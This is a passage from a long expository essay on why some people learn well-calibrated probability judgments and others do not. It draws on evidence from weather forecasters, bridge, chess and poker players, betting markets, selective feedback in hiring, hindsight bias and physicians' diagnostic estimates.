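Historical averages don't explain why the forecasts were right on average, because forecasters in both Philadelphia and St. Louis followed the weather they were getting instead. In Philadelphia, precipitation fell in only 18% of the periods, compared with a 20-year base rate of 22.5%, and the forecasts for 12 to 24 hours ahead averaged 18%. The St. Louis experiment took place in an unusually wet winter. The official gauge there had recorded precipitation in 18.4% of periods in those months over 15 years,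 and all 20 gauges in the experiment exceeded that figure. The forecasts averaged 22.9%, which was almost exactly right for that winter.

Computer guidance is a more serious alternative explanation. A central office uses a statistical formula to produce forecasts and sends them to local forecasters, who can copy or adjust them. If the formula is well calibrated, a forecaster who copies its forecasts will be too, without having learned anything.

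Computed probabilities cannot have been the original cause of forecasters' good calibration, because the Weather Bureau began sending them to its forecasters in September 1968, more than three years after the Philadelphia trial ended. They may well have contributed to the calibration found in later studies. Forecasters routinely received them by the early 1970s, and Murphy and Winkler thought their influence important enough to run an experiment on it at the offices in Great Falls, Montana, and Seattle.

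The *National Weather Service Public Forecast Verification Summary* for 1973 to 1978 (Cooley, Zbar and colleagues) found that local offices still beat the central guidance on temperature and precipitation nationwide, though their lead generally shrank over the five years. The summary compared overall accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the local offices were better calibrated or just better at distinguishing between days with different weather.

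Meteorologists have only ordinary calibration on general-knowledge questions, so it seems unlikely that meteorology attracts people who are naturally good at judging their own certainty.

### Did the scoring matter more than the weather?

The remaining explanation is the forecasters' own practice, in which they always stated explicit probabilities and usually had them scored. The Weather Bureau recorded the stated probabilities and the outcomes, and at least one region encouraged forecasters to learn from these records. In 1967 Lawrence Hughes wrote a memorandum for the Central Region, which included the Denver office, on using the region's verification printout to improve precipitation probabilities. The national service went on to score local forecasts and central guidance side by side for decades, which gave Carter and Polger enough consistent data to write *A 20-Year Summary of National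 Weather Service Verification Results*. According to the review *Probability Forecasting in Meteorology* (1984), no other field had such large sets of probability forecasts evaluated in detail.

Weather forecasters had a numerical scale and received scores as well as seeing outcomes, so they are not a pure example of learning from outcomes. The Zierikzee result suggests that the scores helped beyond the outcomes themselves, but no study here compares forecasters who saw both with similar forecasters who saw only outcomes.

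Formal training in probability probably contributed less. After their 1972 survey, Murphy and Winkler (1974) wrote in *Probability Forecasts* that forecasters were confused about some aspects of probability forecasting and recommended a training manual. The forecasters in St. Louis started their experiment only months after that survey and still did very well on the familiar question.

### When forecasters have a reason to shade the number

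Even with good feedback, forecasters may not announce the probabilities they believe. In the same survey, about half said their impressions of how the public interpreted rain probabilities affected their forecasts. Some moved their numbers toward 0% or 100%, and others toward the base rate.

A calibration curve for a whole office can hide miscalibration in individual forecasters. Suppose one forecaster says 80% when she believes the chance of rain is 70%, and a colleague says 80% when he believes it is 90%. If their beliefs are accurate and they forecast 80% equally often, it will rain after 80% of these forecasts, so the office will look perfectly calibrated at 80% even though neither forecaster is.

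Forecasters are more tempted to overforecast when safety is at stake. The psychologist Joslyn (2007) notes that experienced forecasters generally give reliable probabilities, but cites evidence from 2003 that they forecast an event too often when safety was at issue. The Australian research centre CAWCR says that deliberately overforecasting a rare event, such as fog at an airport, may be justified if missing it would have very serious consequences.

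This is sensible for a yes-or-no warning. If missing fog is 20 times as costly as a false alarm, then an airport with a chance p of fog should prepare whenever

20p > 1 − p

or in other words whenever p is greater than 1/21, about 5%. Most of the warnings at that threshold will be false alarms, and the airport will still be better off. But the forecaster can announce "5%" and let the airport decide to prepare. Saying "50%" to make sure that people act would ruin the calibration of the forecasts, and it would mislead an airline for which a false alarm is more expensive.

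Rare events are also harder to learn from, even for a forecaster with no reason to exaggerate. A forecaster who gives a 30% chance of a severe storm ten times a year would need more than 80 such forecasts, made over more than eight years, to tell with reasonable confidence whether the true frequency was 30% or 20%. For ordinary rain, the Philadelphia office made almost that many 30% forecasts in two years for a single forecast period. The same forecaster can therefore be well calibrated about rain and poorly calibrated about storms, even when the outcomes of both are equally prompt and clear.

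### Who makes the probabilities now?

Computers now do much of the forecasting. In ensemble forecasting, forecasting centres run a weather model many times, with slightly different starting conditions or different versions of the model, and look at how much the results vary. *Parametric model for post-processing visibility ensemble forecasts* (2023) describes this approach as the state of the art. If 14 of 20 runs produce rain, the simplest estimate of the chance of rain is 70%.

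That estimate may be poorly calibrated, so researchers correct it using past forecasts and outcomes. If rain fell on only 60% of the past occasions when 14 of 20 runs predicted it, the correction would lower the 70% estimate to about 60%. The Dutch forecasters at Zierikzee had to make this kind of adjustment in their heads after seeing their first year's results, whereas a statistical model can apply it consistently to every forecast.

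Machine learning has since extended the method to conditions that are harder to predict. Wolters, Schmeits and Whan (2025), in *Probabilistic Forecasting of Cloud-Base Height and Visibility Using Quantile Regression Forests*, combined weather-model output with observations to produce probabilities of low cloud and poor visibility for aviation. The system aids human forecasters rather than replacing them. Its forecasts of the most extreme conditions did not always improve on the reference forecast, although the researchers argue that they could still give forecasters valuable indications. Rare events are also a problem for the system because it has few past cases to learn from.

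A forecaster today could have an excellent calibration record just by repeating the probability a computer produces. The forecasts made in Philadelphia in the early 1960s are therefore better evidence of how people learn to judge their own certainty than today's more accurate forecasts.

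## Why are expert bridge players calibrated when club players are not?

Bridge players learn even sooner than weather forecasters whether they were right, usually within minutes. But they rarely state probabilities, and nobody scores the ones they have in mind. In Keren's study, experienced club players were less well calibrated than experts, which suggests that seeing outcomes is not enough. Experts may learn more from the same outcomes, or good judges may be more likely to become experts. The existing studies can't fully distinguish these explanations.

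### Why bidding calls for a probability

Bridge is a game for two pairs, and each player holds 13 cards. In each of 13 rounds, called tricks, everyone plays one card and the best card wins. Before play starts, the pairs compete in an auction, and the winning pair takes on a contract to win at least a certain number of tricks. One member of that pair, the declarer, plays both partners' cards, while the other, the dummy, sits out. The other pair, the defenders, try to defeat the contract.

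The scoring makes each bid a bet. Suppose spades are trumps and a pair must choose between committing to nine tricks and committing to ten. At the lower of the two levels of stakes in bridge, taking ten tricks scores 420 points if the pair committed to ten and 170 if it committed to nine. Taking only nine costs 50 points under the higher contract and earns 140 under the lower one. The higher contract therefore gains 250 points when it succeeds and loses 190 when it fails, so if p is the chance of taking ten tricks, it pays to bid it when

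250p > 190(1 − p)

or in other words when p is above about 43%.

Defenders make a similar judgment when they decide whether to "double", which raises the penalty if the contract fails and the reward if it succeeds. Doubling this ten-trick contract gains the defenders 50 points if it fails by one trick and loses them 170 if it succeeds. Doubling is therefore worthwhile only if the chance of success is below about 23%, though this threshold is somewhat higher if the contract may fail by several tricks.

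### What Keren found

Keren asked 16 expert and 28 amateur players to estimate the probability that the declarer would make the contract. The mean error in the table is the average estimate minus the share of contracts made.

| | Experts | Amateurs |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates | 448 | 672 |
| Mean error | −0.046 | +0.107 |
| Estimates of 100% | 2.5% | 29.2% |
| Contracts made when rated certain | 100% | 78% |
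| Doubled contracts made | 1 of 26 | 8 of 17 |

The main difference is how often the players claimed to be certain. Amateurs did so in 29.2% of their estimates and were wrong in 22% of those cases. These estimates account for 0.292 × 0.22 = 0.064 of their mean error of 0.107, or about 60%, which would have disappeared if the amateurs had said 78% whenever they felt certain.

The experts were right every time they were certain, but that was only about 11 estimates (2.5% of 448). Players who were right 78% of the time would get all 11 right about 6% of the time. The better evidence of the experts' judgment is that they claimed certainty so rarely.

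The number of estimates also overstates how much evidence there is, because the players at one table judge the same contract. If an unlucky lie of the cards defeats it, all their estimates will be too high. If all four players rated every deal, the experts' 448 estimates cover only 112 contracts and the amateurs' 672 cover 168. If contracts succeed about 70% of the time, chance alone would typically move the mean error by about 4 percentage points in either group. The experts' apparent underconfidence of 4.6 points could easily be luck, but the amateurs' mean error of 10.7 points probably isn't. The evidence is weaker still if several tables played the same deals, as they usually do in tournaments.

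The difference extended to doubling, a decision that can lose points. When the experts' opponents doubled, the contract nearly always failed. The amateurs' doubled contracts succeeded almost half the time, so these doubles lost points on average unless the contracts that failed did so by more than one trick. However, doubling mostly tests discrimination, since a defender has to pick out the contracts that will fail.

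### Amateurs in Warsaw

*Calibration and incentives* (Krawczyk and Wilamowski, 2022), a larger study, found nearly the same overconfidence in other amateurs. The researchers collected 2,318 forecasts from 190 players at four amateur tournaments in Warsaw. As soon as the auction ended, players privately wrote down the chance that the declarer would make the contract. Only about 75% of the contracts they considered certain or almost certain succeeded, close to the 78% in Keren's study. They were also overconfident that contracts would fail, since about 40% of those they considered impossible or very unlikely succeeded.

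Wishful thinking probably doesn't explain why club players are less well calibrated than experts, because declarers, dummies and defenders made very similar forecasts. The declarer and the dummy both want the contract to succeed, so optimism would have led both to give higher probabilities than the defenders. Too much faith in their own card play would have raised only the declarers' forecasts, since the dummy has no say in the play. Wishful thinking can bias other predictions. Simmons and Massey (2012), in *Is Optimism Real?*, offered American football fans either $5 or $50 for correctly predicting the winner of a game. Even with $50 at stake, fans of one of the teams were much more likely to pick that team than neutral fans were.

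Paying the Warsaw players for accuracy made no detectable difference to their performance. At two tournaments, three randomly chosen participants each received a flat 100 zlotys, about 23 euros. At the other two, the three winners each received between 0 and 200 zlotys, depending on their Brier scores.

This is weak evidence that money can't help, because the incentive was tiny. Each tournament with accuracy payments had about 40 players in the study, so a player had roughly an 8% chance of being picked. If the payment was proportional to the score, improving a Brier score from 0.25 to 0.20 would have raised the prize by 10 zlotys, for an expected gain of about 0.8 zlotys, or less than 20 euro cents. The organizers also didn't explain in detail how they would calculate the payment. Krawczyk and Wilamowski acknowledge that the players may have been trying to predict correctly even without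 the payment.

### From a feeling to a number

Keren divides a probability judgment into two steps. The player first forms a feeling of certainty from the cards and the auction, and then translates that feeling into a number. Either step can go wrong, and a calibration curve shows only their combined result. An amateur may overlook a way for the contract to fail and so feel too safe. Or he may sense the risk correctly but say "100%" because he says that about any contract he expects to make.

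Keren thinks feedback can improve both steps, but only when the cases are related. Bridge players can improve the first step by learning which features of a hand tend to defeat a contract, and the second by learning, for example, that contracts that felt like the current one succeeded about eight times in ten.

Related cases can't be sufficient, though, because the amateurs had them too, along with long experience and an outcome after every deal. The second step is particularly hard to learn from outcomes, because players hardly ever give a probability of making a contract before they see the result. Krawczyk and Wilamowski note that bridge players' forecasts are rarely very explicit and that players never voice them before the end of play.

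Bridge scoring only partly fills this gap. A player who considers a contract certain when its chance is really 78% will bid it, which is the right decision if the threshold is 43%. His overconfidence loses him no points on the bid. In this respect, bridge scoring resembles a simple count of right and wrong calls.

Overconfidence may hurt a declarer when he plays the cards. Krawczyk and Wilamowski point out that fighting for extra tricks makes sense only when the contract is unlikely to fail. A declarer who treats a 78% chance of success as certain may risk the contract for one extra trick. An expert who knows how to protect the contract has more reason to notice this mistake than an amateur who would have played the same cards regardless.

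### What else could separate the two groups?

Club players see plenty of outcomes, although experts have usually played more. Suppose an amateur plays 24 deals one evening a week and is as overconfident as those in Keren's study. In a year, he will feel certain about the outcome of roughly 360 contracts and be wrong about 80 of them, more than one a week. Even one year of these results should be enough to correct his overconfidence if he kept a record.

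Reviewing hands may matter more for calibration than playing them. After a contract fails, a player who goes back through the hand can ask whether the failure was foreseeable and how often the same line of play would work, rather than blaming bad luck and moving on. Tournament players can also compare their result with those at other tables that had the same cards. Club players in such events have this information too, so any advantage for experts would come from using it more thoroughly.

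Feedback doesn't always correct players' overoptimistic predictions. In *Unskilled and optimistic*, Simons (2013) asked members of a local bridge club to predict their results before each session over two months, and gave them accurate feedback afterwards. They kept predicting better results than they achieved, and weaker players overestimated the most. Yet the players knew how good they were compared with the others and remembered their past results without bias. They seem to have expected each session to go better than the ones before. The players were predicting their own scores rather than giving the probability of an event, so the same feedback might have worked better on their judgments of single contracts.

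Experts also have better mental models of the game, and some of their probabilities come from arithmetic rather than experience. If the opponents hold five cards of a suit, the cards will split three and two about 68% of the time, and bridge books print tables of such figures. A contract that needs two independent 50% chances to succeed will make 25% of the time, and one that needs only one of them will make 75% of the time. A player who has learned to break a contract down like this has a reason not to call it "certain". Before the first card is played, the player must still guess at the hidden hands from the auction, so the arithmetic gives only part of the answer. But to the extent that experts rely on arithmetic, they owe their calibration to study as well as to feedback.

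The last possibility is that experts didn't learn calibration at all. Players who judge their chances well will make better bids and doubles, win more, and rise through the ranks, while poor judges remain in the clubs. Suppose that 20% of players are naturally good judges and that this makes them three times as likely to reach the top. Good judges would then make up about 43% of the top players, even if nobody improved. If they were ten times as likely to reach the top, the figure would be 71%. Since Keren compared two existing groups, his results fit this explanation as well as learning.

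In tournament chess, too, stronger players are better calibrated. *Overconfidence Persists Despite Years of Accurate, Precise, Public, and Continuous Feedback* reports a survey experiment and its replication, covering 3,388 players with an average of 18.8 years of tournament experience. Chess players have a public rating that rises and falls with their results. On average, the players surveyed claimed to be 89 points better than their rating, which implies that they would outscore an equally rated opponent by nearly two to one. Low-rated players overestimated themselves most, while the top-rated players' estimates matched their ratings.

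Some players may have been improving faster than their ratings showed, but only 11.3% of those who overrated themselves reached within a year the rating they had claimed. Many players therefore still overrated themselves after nearly two decades of accurate feedback. The survey doesn't show whether the top players had once overrated themselves too. To find out, researchers would have to ask beginners to rate themselves and then follow them for years, including those who never became good.

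### Poker players and betting markets

Poker players estimate probabilities surprisingly well, even though they get worse feedback than bridge players. A hand often ends when everyone but one player gives up, so nobody learns whose cards would have won. In *Probability estimation in poker*, Liley and Rakow (2010) asked 69 moderately experienced players to estimate, early in a hand, their chance of ending up with the best cards. They compared these estimates with the true probabilities rather than with single wins and losses, so luck didn't distort the results. For more than five-sixths of the players, the correlation between estimated and true probabilities was above 0.8.

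A high correlation shows discrimination rather than calibration, but Liley and Rakow also found that players overestimated their chances only slightly, and mainly when the true chance was below 70%. This suggests that non-experts can judge their chances fairly well even when several of the usual conditions for good calibration are absent.

In their remaining errors, the players gave slightly too much weight to their own two cards and too little to the number of opponents. In Texas hold'em, for example, a pair of aces wins about 85% of the time against one random hand but only about 31% against nine. The aces look the same in both cases, so a player has to think about cards he can't see to notice the difference.

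In betting markets, outcomes are prompt and unambiguous, and money is at stake. *Bettors' Use of Dynamic Information* cites a 2001 betting study by Johnson and Bruce as an example of excellent calibration in natural settings. Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026), in *Makers and Takers*, later analyzed over 300,000 contracts on Kalshi, an American market where people bet on events. A contract pays $1 if the event happens, so a price of 5 cents can be read as a probability of about 5%. Prices were informative and became more accurate as closing approached. But cheap contracts won far less often than buyers needed to break even, and Bürgi and colleagues report very large average losses on those priced below 10 cents. Expensive contracts did much better, and some earned small profits.

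In the Warsaw forecasts, the bridge players' low probabilities were too low, whereas the market's low prices were too high when read as probabilities. But a price may not match anyone's estimate of the probability. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) cites several possible causes of this bias, including attitudes to risk, misjudged probabilities, unequal information and the way the market works. For example, someone who pays 5 cents for a 2% chance may know the odds and enjoy betting on long shots.

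## How can years of outcomes teach false confidence?

Bridge players see every contract succeed or fail. People in a wicked environment may not see every outcome, and years of experience can make them more confident without making them more accurate. In *Confidence in Judgment* (1978), the psychologists Einhorn and Hogarth asked why people trust their own judgment so much when research shows it to be poor, and looked for the answer in the outcomes people see. More experience corrects some faults in this feedback and makes others worse.

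### Too few outcomes

Suppose someone says "80%" and is right 70% of the time. Even with a perfect record of the outcomes, he needs a fairly large number of them to tell this gap from bad luck. NIST's *Sample sizes required*, a page in the US standards agency's statistics handbook, derives the usual formula:

n = [z₁√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z₂√(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₀ − p₁)²

Here p₀ is the stated probability, 0.8, and p₁ is the true success rate, 0.7. Setting z₁ to 1.96 allows a 5% risk of seeing a gap where none exists, and setting z₂ to 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. Then

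n = (1.96 × 0.4 + 0.84 × 0.458)² / 0.01 ≈ 137

A person who makes one such judgment a day collects 137 outcomes in four and a half months, but at two a year, collecting that many takes more than 68 years. Only judgments made with 80% confidence count, so someone who uses that figure for a fifth of his cases needs five times as long, unless he combines evidence from other confidence levels.

A large gap between confidence and accuracy takes far fewer outcomes to detect than a small one. Larrick and Feiler write that people who are 90% confident are typically right about 70% of the time, and by the same formula about 24 outcomes would reveal an error that large. Detecting the difference between 80% and 75% would take more than 500.

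A short record can also support a false belief. After five years at two judgments a year, the person who is right 70% of the time has ten outcomes. There is a 38% chance that he was right at least eight times, which would seem to justify saying "80%".

Rare failures are especially easy to miss. If something goes wrong in 5% of cases, 60% of people who have handled ten cases have never seen it happen. Erev, Cohen and Yakobi (2022) report in *On the descriptive value of the reliance on small-samples assumption* that people who repeatedly make the same kind of decision tend to give rare events too little weight. Researchers disagree about why. Studies of overall choice rates suggest that people rely on small samples of their experience, while studies of individual decisions suggest that a sizable minority respond very strongly to the most recent outcome.

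### Seeing only the people you chose

Einhorn and Hogarth's model applies when someone judges cases in order to decide what to do with them, as in hiring or admissions. Four variables determine the outcomes a selector sees:

- The selection ratio is the share of applicants she accepts.
- The base rate is the share of all applicants who would succeed.
- The validity of her judgment is how closely her ratings match who would succeed.
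- The treatment effect is the difference that acceptance itself makes to a person's chances, for example through training.

Suppose 1,000 people apply to a college course, and 600 of them would succeed without extra support. The selector has no skill, so the 200 people she admits are no better than average, and 120 of them would succeed without extra support. But the college gives its students that support, which raises their success rate to 80%. The selector sees 160 successes and 40 failures, and she never sees how the rejected applicants would have done.

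If she says that an admitted student has an 80% chance of success, she is right. But she wrongly believes that she chose the students well, when she could have expected the same 160 successes from drawing lots. With the same support, 640 of the 800 applicants she rejected would also have succeeded. If she is 80% sure that each of them would have failed, she is badly overconfident about most of the people she judged, yet her calibration curve for admitted students will look perfect.

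The success rate she sees depends on all four variables, so it says little about her skill:

| Selector's skill | Would succeed unaided, out of 1,000 | Admitted | Effect of support | Success rate she sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 600 | 200 | None | 60% |
| None | 600 | 200 | Raises success to 80% | 80% |
| None | 900 | 200 | None | 90% |
| Perfect | 600 | 200 | None | 100% |
| Perfect | 600 | 800 | None | 75% |

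In the last row, a selector who never misjudges anyone has to fill 800 places, so she admits all 600 people who will succeed and 200 who won't. Her record is worse than that of the unskilled selector whose students get support.

In a later review, *Behavioral Decision Theory*, Einhorn and Hogarth (1981) write that the model showed people can learn and maintain overconfidence in poor judgment under a wide range of conditions. They also suggest why the 40 failures may not trouble the selector much. In experiments with simulated opinion polls, the psychologist William Estes found that people remembered how many times something had happened rather than how probable it was. To turn a count into a probability, they also have to pay attention to the times it didn't happen. A selector who thinks in counts will remember 160 successes after one year and 1,600 after ten.

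She may also explain away her failures. Highhouse argues in *Stubborn Reliance on Intuition and Subjectivity in Employee Selection* that people implicitly believe near-perfect prediction of job performance is possible. Someone who believes this can treat each bad hire as a mistake she could have avoided by looking harder, rather than as a sign that her ratings predict performance poorly.

The selector could test herself by admitting 20 applicants at random from those she would otherwise reject. If she has no skill, about 16 of them will succeed, the same rate as among the applicants she chose. If only eight do, her ratings have some predictive value.

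### When a prediction helps make itself true

Seeing every outcome does not solve the problem if the decision also changes the outcome. In Einhorn and Hogarth's example, a waiter in a busy restaurant believes he can tell which customers will tip generously and gives them better service, which can itself increase their tips.

Suppose good service earns a generous tip from 70% of customers and poor service from 40%, whoever they are. The waiter can't read people, but 70% of the customers he favors tip well, compared with 40% of the rest. Unlike the college selector, he sees how both groups turn out. If he forecast a 70% chance of a good tip for each customer he favored and 40% for each of the others, he would be perfectly calibrated and would appear to discriminate well between customers. But as with the typhoid doctor, his record doesn't show whether his guesses were any good.

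He could find out by giving poor service to half of the customers he expects to tip well and good service to half of the others. Einhorn and Hogarth point out that he risks losing income if his judgment is accurate, and that people who understand this problem may still choose not to learn. If his judgment is worthless, which he can't know beforehand, the experiment costs him nothing on average. With 100 customers in each group, he would expect 70 + 40 = 110 generous tips before the experiment and 35 + 20 + 35 + 20 = 110 during it.

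Einhorn called such situations "outcome-irrelevant learning structures". When people misunderstand how a task works, good outcomes may not correct their judgment and may even make it worse. The review also cites the psychologist Kenneth Hammond's point that experiments are the most powerful way to learn how one thing affects another but the least feasible, so people mostly rely on unaided intuition.

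### Late and ambiguous results

Einhorn and Hogarth describe closeness in time as an important clue that an action caused an outcome. Delay removes this clue and gives other causes time to intervene. In Larrick and Feiler's example, emergency doctors see how a patient does at first but not the full long-term effects of their decisions. Even if the doctors heard about those effects later, the patient's behavior and other treatment would also have affected the result.

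Delay also lets mistakes pile up. Someone who makes one judgment a week and waits two years for each result makes 104 judgments before learning how the first turned out. If he keeps good records, he only has to wait longer for his 137 outcomes, about 4.6 years instead of 2.6. Without records, he also has to remember for two years what he noticed and how sure he was.

Waiting for feedback may also make people more confident. Larrick and Feiler cite research in which people greatly overestimated their own performance when they expected no feedback, but were more modest when they expected immediate, accurate feedback.

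An ambiguous outcome can do more harm than a late one, because people can interpret it in their own favor. A consultant who predicts that a merger "will face challenges" can count almost any result as a success. People who use numbers have the same problem if they don't define the event precisely. The person described earlier, who says 80% and is right 70% of the time, gets 30 of every 100 judgments wrong. If he counts ten of those as "basically right", he records 80 successes and looks perfectly calibrated, and more cases won't reveal the error while he keeps scoring them this way.

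When an event is unique, even a precise definition doesn't help much in checking an estimate of its probability. Fischhoff, in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003), asks who could refute a claim that the chance of a nuclear war in the 1960s was zero, 7% or 98.6%. Since there was no such war, the only estimate we know to be wrong is 100%.

### Remembering that you knew it all along

People who don't write down their probabilities must rely on memory, and learning the outcome can change what they remember. Fischhoff tested this effect, now known as hindsight bias, by giving students short descriptions of real events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. One group estimated the probability of each of four possible outcomes without knowing what had happened. He told four other groups that one of these outcomes had occurred, naming a different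 one to each group.

Telling students that an outcome had occurred raised the probability they gave it by an average of 10.8 percentage points. In one version of the British–Gurkha case, students who didn't know the result gave a British victory a 33.8% chance, while those who believed the British had won gave it 57.2%. The probability rose in all 24 comparisons, including those where the reported outcome was false.

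In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as they would have if they hadn't known the outcome. The average difference was still 9.2 points. Fischhoff concluded that people were largely unaware of how much the outcome had affected their judgment.

These students were imagining what they would have thought. Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth also tested people's memory of real forecasts. Before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, people estimated the probability of events such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, they tried to remember their estimates. They remembered their estimates as higher than they had been for events they thought had happened, and lower for events they thought had not.

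The original forecasts were overconfident, since too many of the events that people considered extremely unlikely or impossible did happen. But this overconfidence almost disappeared in the forecasts people remembered making. Although they knew the outcomes, they didn't remember their predictions accurately enough to discover that they had been overconfident.

A small shift in memory can make a record look much better. Suppose a forecaster gives ten events an 80% chance each, and seven of them happen. Her Brier score is

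0.7 × 0.2² + 0.3 × 0.8² = 0.22

If hindsight moves each remembered probability by 10 points toward what happened, she remembers saying 90% for the seven events that occurred and 70% for the three that did not. Her score then appears to be

0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.154

She also seems to have known which events were likelier, although she gave them all the same probability.

FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalog of replications, lists one successful attempt to repeat Fischhoff's experiments and two failures. The successful attempt, a 2021 study of 890 people, repeated the second experiment and found a moderately large effect. The two failures, from 2024 and 2025, also examined whether symptoms of depression affected the bias. The exact size of the bias is therefore uncertain, but a forecaster can easily avoid the problem by writing down each probability before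 the outcome is known.

Hindsight also makes it harder to learn about the subject itself. Fischhoff argues that when people look back on events, they implicitly test the rules they use to understand the world. If they underestimate how surprising the past was, these tests are too easy and give them little reason to change the rules.

### Giving up after a bad experience

Experience can also make people too pessimistic. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this the "hot stove effect", after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that sits on a hot stove lid will never sit on one again, even a cold one. They explored the possibility that ordinary learning from experience produces caution and resistance to change, which researchers usually attribute to personality or organizational culture.

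People repeat what has gone well and avoid what has gone badly. If they overrate an option, they keep choosing it and find out that they were wrong, but if they underrate it, they stop choosing it and get no more outcomes that could change their minds.

For example, 100 customers have a supplier who always delivers in five days. They each try a new one, which takes either one day or seven, with equal probability. The new supplier is faster on average, at four days. But about 50 customers wait seven days for their first order and never use it again. If the other 50 keep ordering for long enough to learn the true average, the average belief among all 100 customers is

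(50 × 7 + 50 × 4) / 100 = 5.5 days

On average, these customers think the better supplier is the slower one. The half who gave up only believed what they saw and acted on it, though they may look as if they dislike risk. If the new supplier had taken exactly four days every time, nobody would have left.

People can keep underrating an option even if they don't avoid it completely. Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* extends the theory to people who choose an option less often when they think it is inferior. They still get some outcomes that could correct an opinion that is too low, but fewer than they would get if their opinion were too high.

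Similarly, a manager who gives an employee an important task, sees it go badly and never gives her another may underestimate her for years. Larrick and Feiler report that one-sided feedback can lead managers to underestimate their employees' abilities and trustworthiness. They also suggest that people experiment too little because they are overconfident about what they know and because failure harms them socially.

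Selective feedback can therefore make the same person too optimistic about some things and too pessimistic about others. The college selector overrates her own skill and underrates the applicants she rejected, and both errors persist because she never sees those applicants take the course.

### What more experience cures

More experience helps most when the only problem is too few outcomes. Delayed feedback is also manageable if people keep records, but learning may still be slow. Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel (2020) gave people a simple probability problem and 200 rounds of feedback. Most of them began by neglecting the base rate. A control group faced a version that offered similar opportunities to learn but didn't invite this mistake. After 200 rounds, the first group's beliefs remained further from the correct answer than the control group's. The researchers linked this gap to people who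 had started with the wrong idea and paid only partial attention to the feedback.

In *Expertise*, Collins describes a 1991 experiment in which MBA students made 20 offers to buy a company and saw the result each time. Only five of the 72 students learned that the best offer was zero. In the usual version of this puzzle, the company is equally likely to be worth anything from $0 to $100 to its owner, who knows the value and accepts any offer that covers it. The company is worth 50% more to the buyer. If the owner accepts an offer of $60, the company is worth an average of $30 to the owner and $45 to the buyer, who loses $15 on average. But the buyer makes a profit on one purchase in three, which is often enough to make the losses look like bad luck.

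With selective feedback, more experience can make false confidence worse. After one year and 200 students, the selector's figure of 80% has a margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points. After ten years and 2,000 students, the margin is less than two points. She has good reason to be surer that her students will succeed, but she has learned nothing about whether she is good at choosing them, and she could easily confuse the two.

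When decisions affect outcomes, growing confidence can make a misleading record look even better. As the waiter becomes surer of his guesses, he may give his favorites even better service and neglect the others more. If 80% of his favorites then tip well and only 30% of the others do, his predictions will look more accurate than before, even though he is still guessing.

More time doesn't help people who have given up on something, because they get no new outcomes from it. The customers who left the faster supplier after one slow delivery will know no more about it in ten years unless they order from it again.

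## Why does clinical experience leave many doctors miscalibrated?

Some of the best-known evidence of overconfidence among doctors comes from *Physicians' Use of Probabilistic Information in a Real Clinical Setting* (Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead, 1981), which studied physicians at an outpatient clinic who were assessing patients with a cough for pneumonia. The physicians were judging real patients rather than written cases, and they overestimated the chance of pneumonia. Only 20% of the patients they rated 90% likely to have it actually did, according to *Cognitive Limitations and Methods for Improving Judgments* (Dawson, 1995), a review of research on physicians' judgment.

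The physicians were better at weighing symptoms than at estimating probabilities. Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead found that the physicians responded to differences in how strongly the presence or absence of each symptom pointed to pneumonia. The physicians also appeared to use base-rate information correctly.

Dawson reports that experienced physicians also did very badly with sore throats, putting the average adult patient's chance of a streptococcal infection ("strep throat") at 62% when only 8% had one. With an average error that large, their Brier score could have been no better than 0.54² ≈ 0.29, while an estimate of 8% for every patient would have scored 0.07.

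But doctors did much better on some other judgments in Dawson's review. The table gives their discrimination as an ROC area, the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the condition received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1.

| What the doctors estimated | ROC area | Calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Strep throat in adults | 0.67 | Average estimate 62%, actual rate 8% |
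| Pneumonia in outpatients (a later study) | 0.73 | Poor |
| Heart attack in emergency patients with chest pain | 0.87 | Generally good, but estimates of 30–70% were too high |
| Death in hospital, intensive care patients | 0.83–0.90 | Variable |
| Survival for two and six months, seriously ill patients | 0.78 | Tended to overestimate deaths |

Doctors were worst calibrated on the two conditions they were worst at recognizing. They may also be less likely to find out whether they were right about a cough or a sore throat than about a heart attack or a death, so the table alone can't show whether feedback or difficulty matters more.

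### Does fear of missing a disease inflate the numbers?

Most of the errors in the table overestimate the probability of disease or death. Dawson describes a bias that could produce this pattern, in which doctors give a diagnosis a higher probability because it is undesirable or because they expect to regret missing it. He cites two studies that found this bias in medicine.

A worried doctor can still say "5%" and treat the patient anyway, without inflating the number. The emergency doctors in the heart attack study did something like this. Of their 492 patients, 61 were having heart attacks, and the doctors admitted 53 of those to intensive care, along with 96 patients who weren't. They accepted nearly two false alarms for every heart attack they caught, yet their stated probabilities were mostly well calibrated.

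Practitioners also overestimate probabilities in surveys, where a low estimate can't harm a patient. Morgan and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*, surveyed 553 primary care practitioners, who overestimated the probability of common diagnoses both before and after testing. Their estimates were already too high before they had a result to misread, and these early overestimates were associated with the later ones. Fear for a particular patient can't be the cause, though the practitioners may have carried over a cautious habit from the clinic.

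Doctors may also be miscalibrated because they pay too little attention to normal findings. In *Physicians' Misunderstanding of Normal Findings*, Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead found that clinicians misused these findings in patients with an acute cough. The possible reasons they discuss include that patients emphasize what is wrong with them and that people find it hard to process "absent problems".

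Ignoring normal findings can make a doctor's estimate of disease much too high. Suppose 5% of coughing patients have pneumonia, so the odds are 1 to 19. A doctor hears an abnormal lung sound that is four times as common in pneumonia patients as in others, which raises the odds to 4 to 19, or about 17%. But the patient's temperature and pulse are normal, and each of these findings is half as common in pneumonia patients as in others. If the three signs are independent, the odds return to 1 to 19. A doctor who counts only the sound will estimate 17% instead of 5%.

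This can't be the whole explanation for the clinic's physicians, who did take some account of absent symptoms. It would also take several such mistakes to turn 20% into 90%.

### Hard cases and steady confidence

Doctors can be much more overconfident about some cases than others. In an online experiment, 118 US general internists diagnosed four written cases, two easier and two harder. Each case unfolded in four stages, from the patient's history to the definitive tests. After each stage, they listed up to three possible diagnoses and rated their confidence from 0 to 10.

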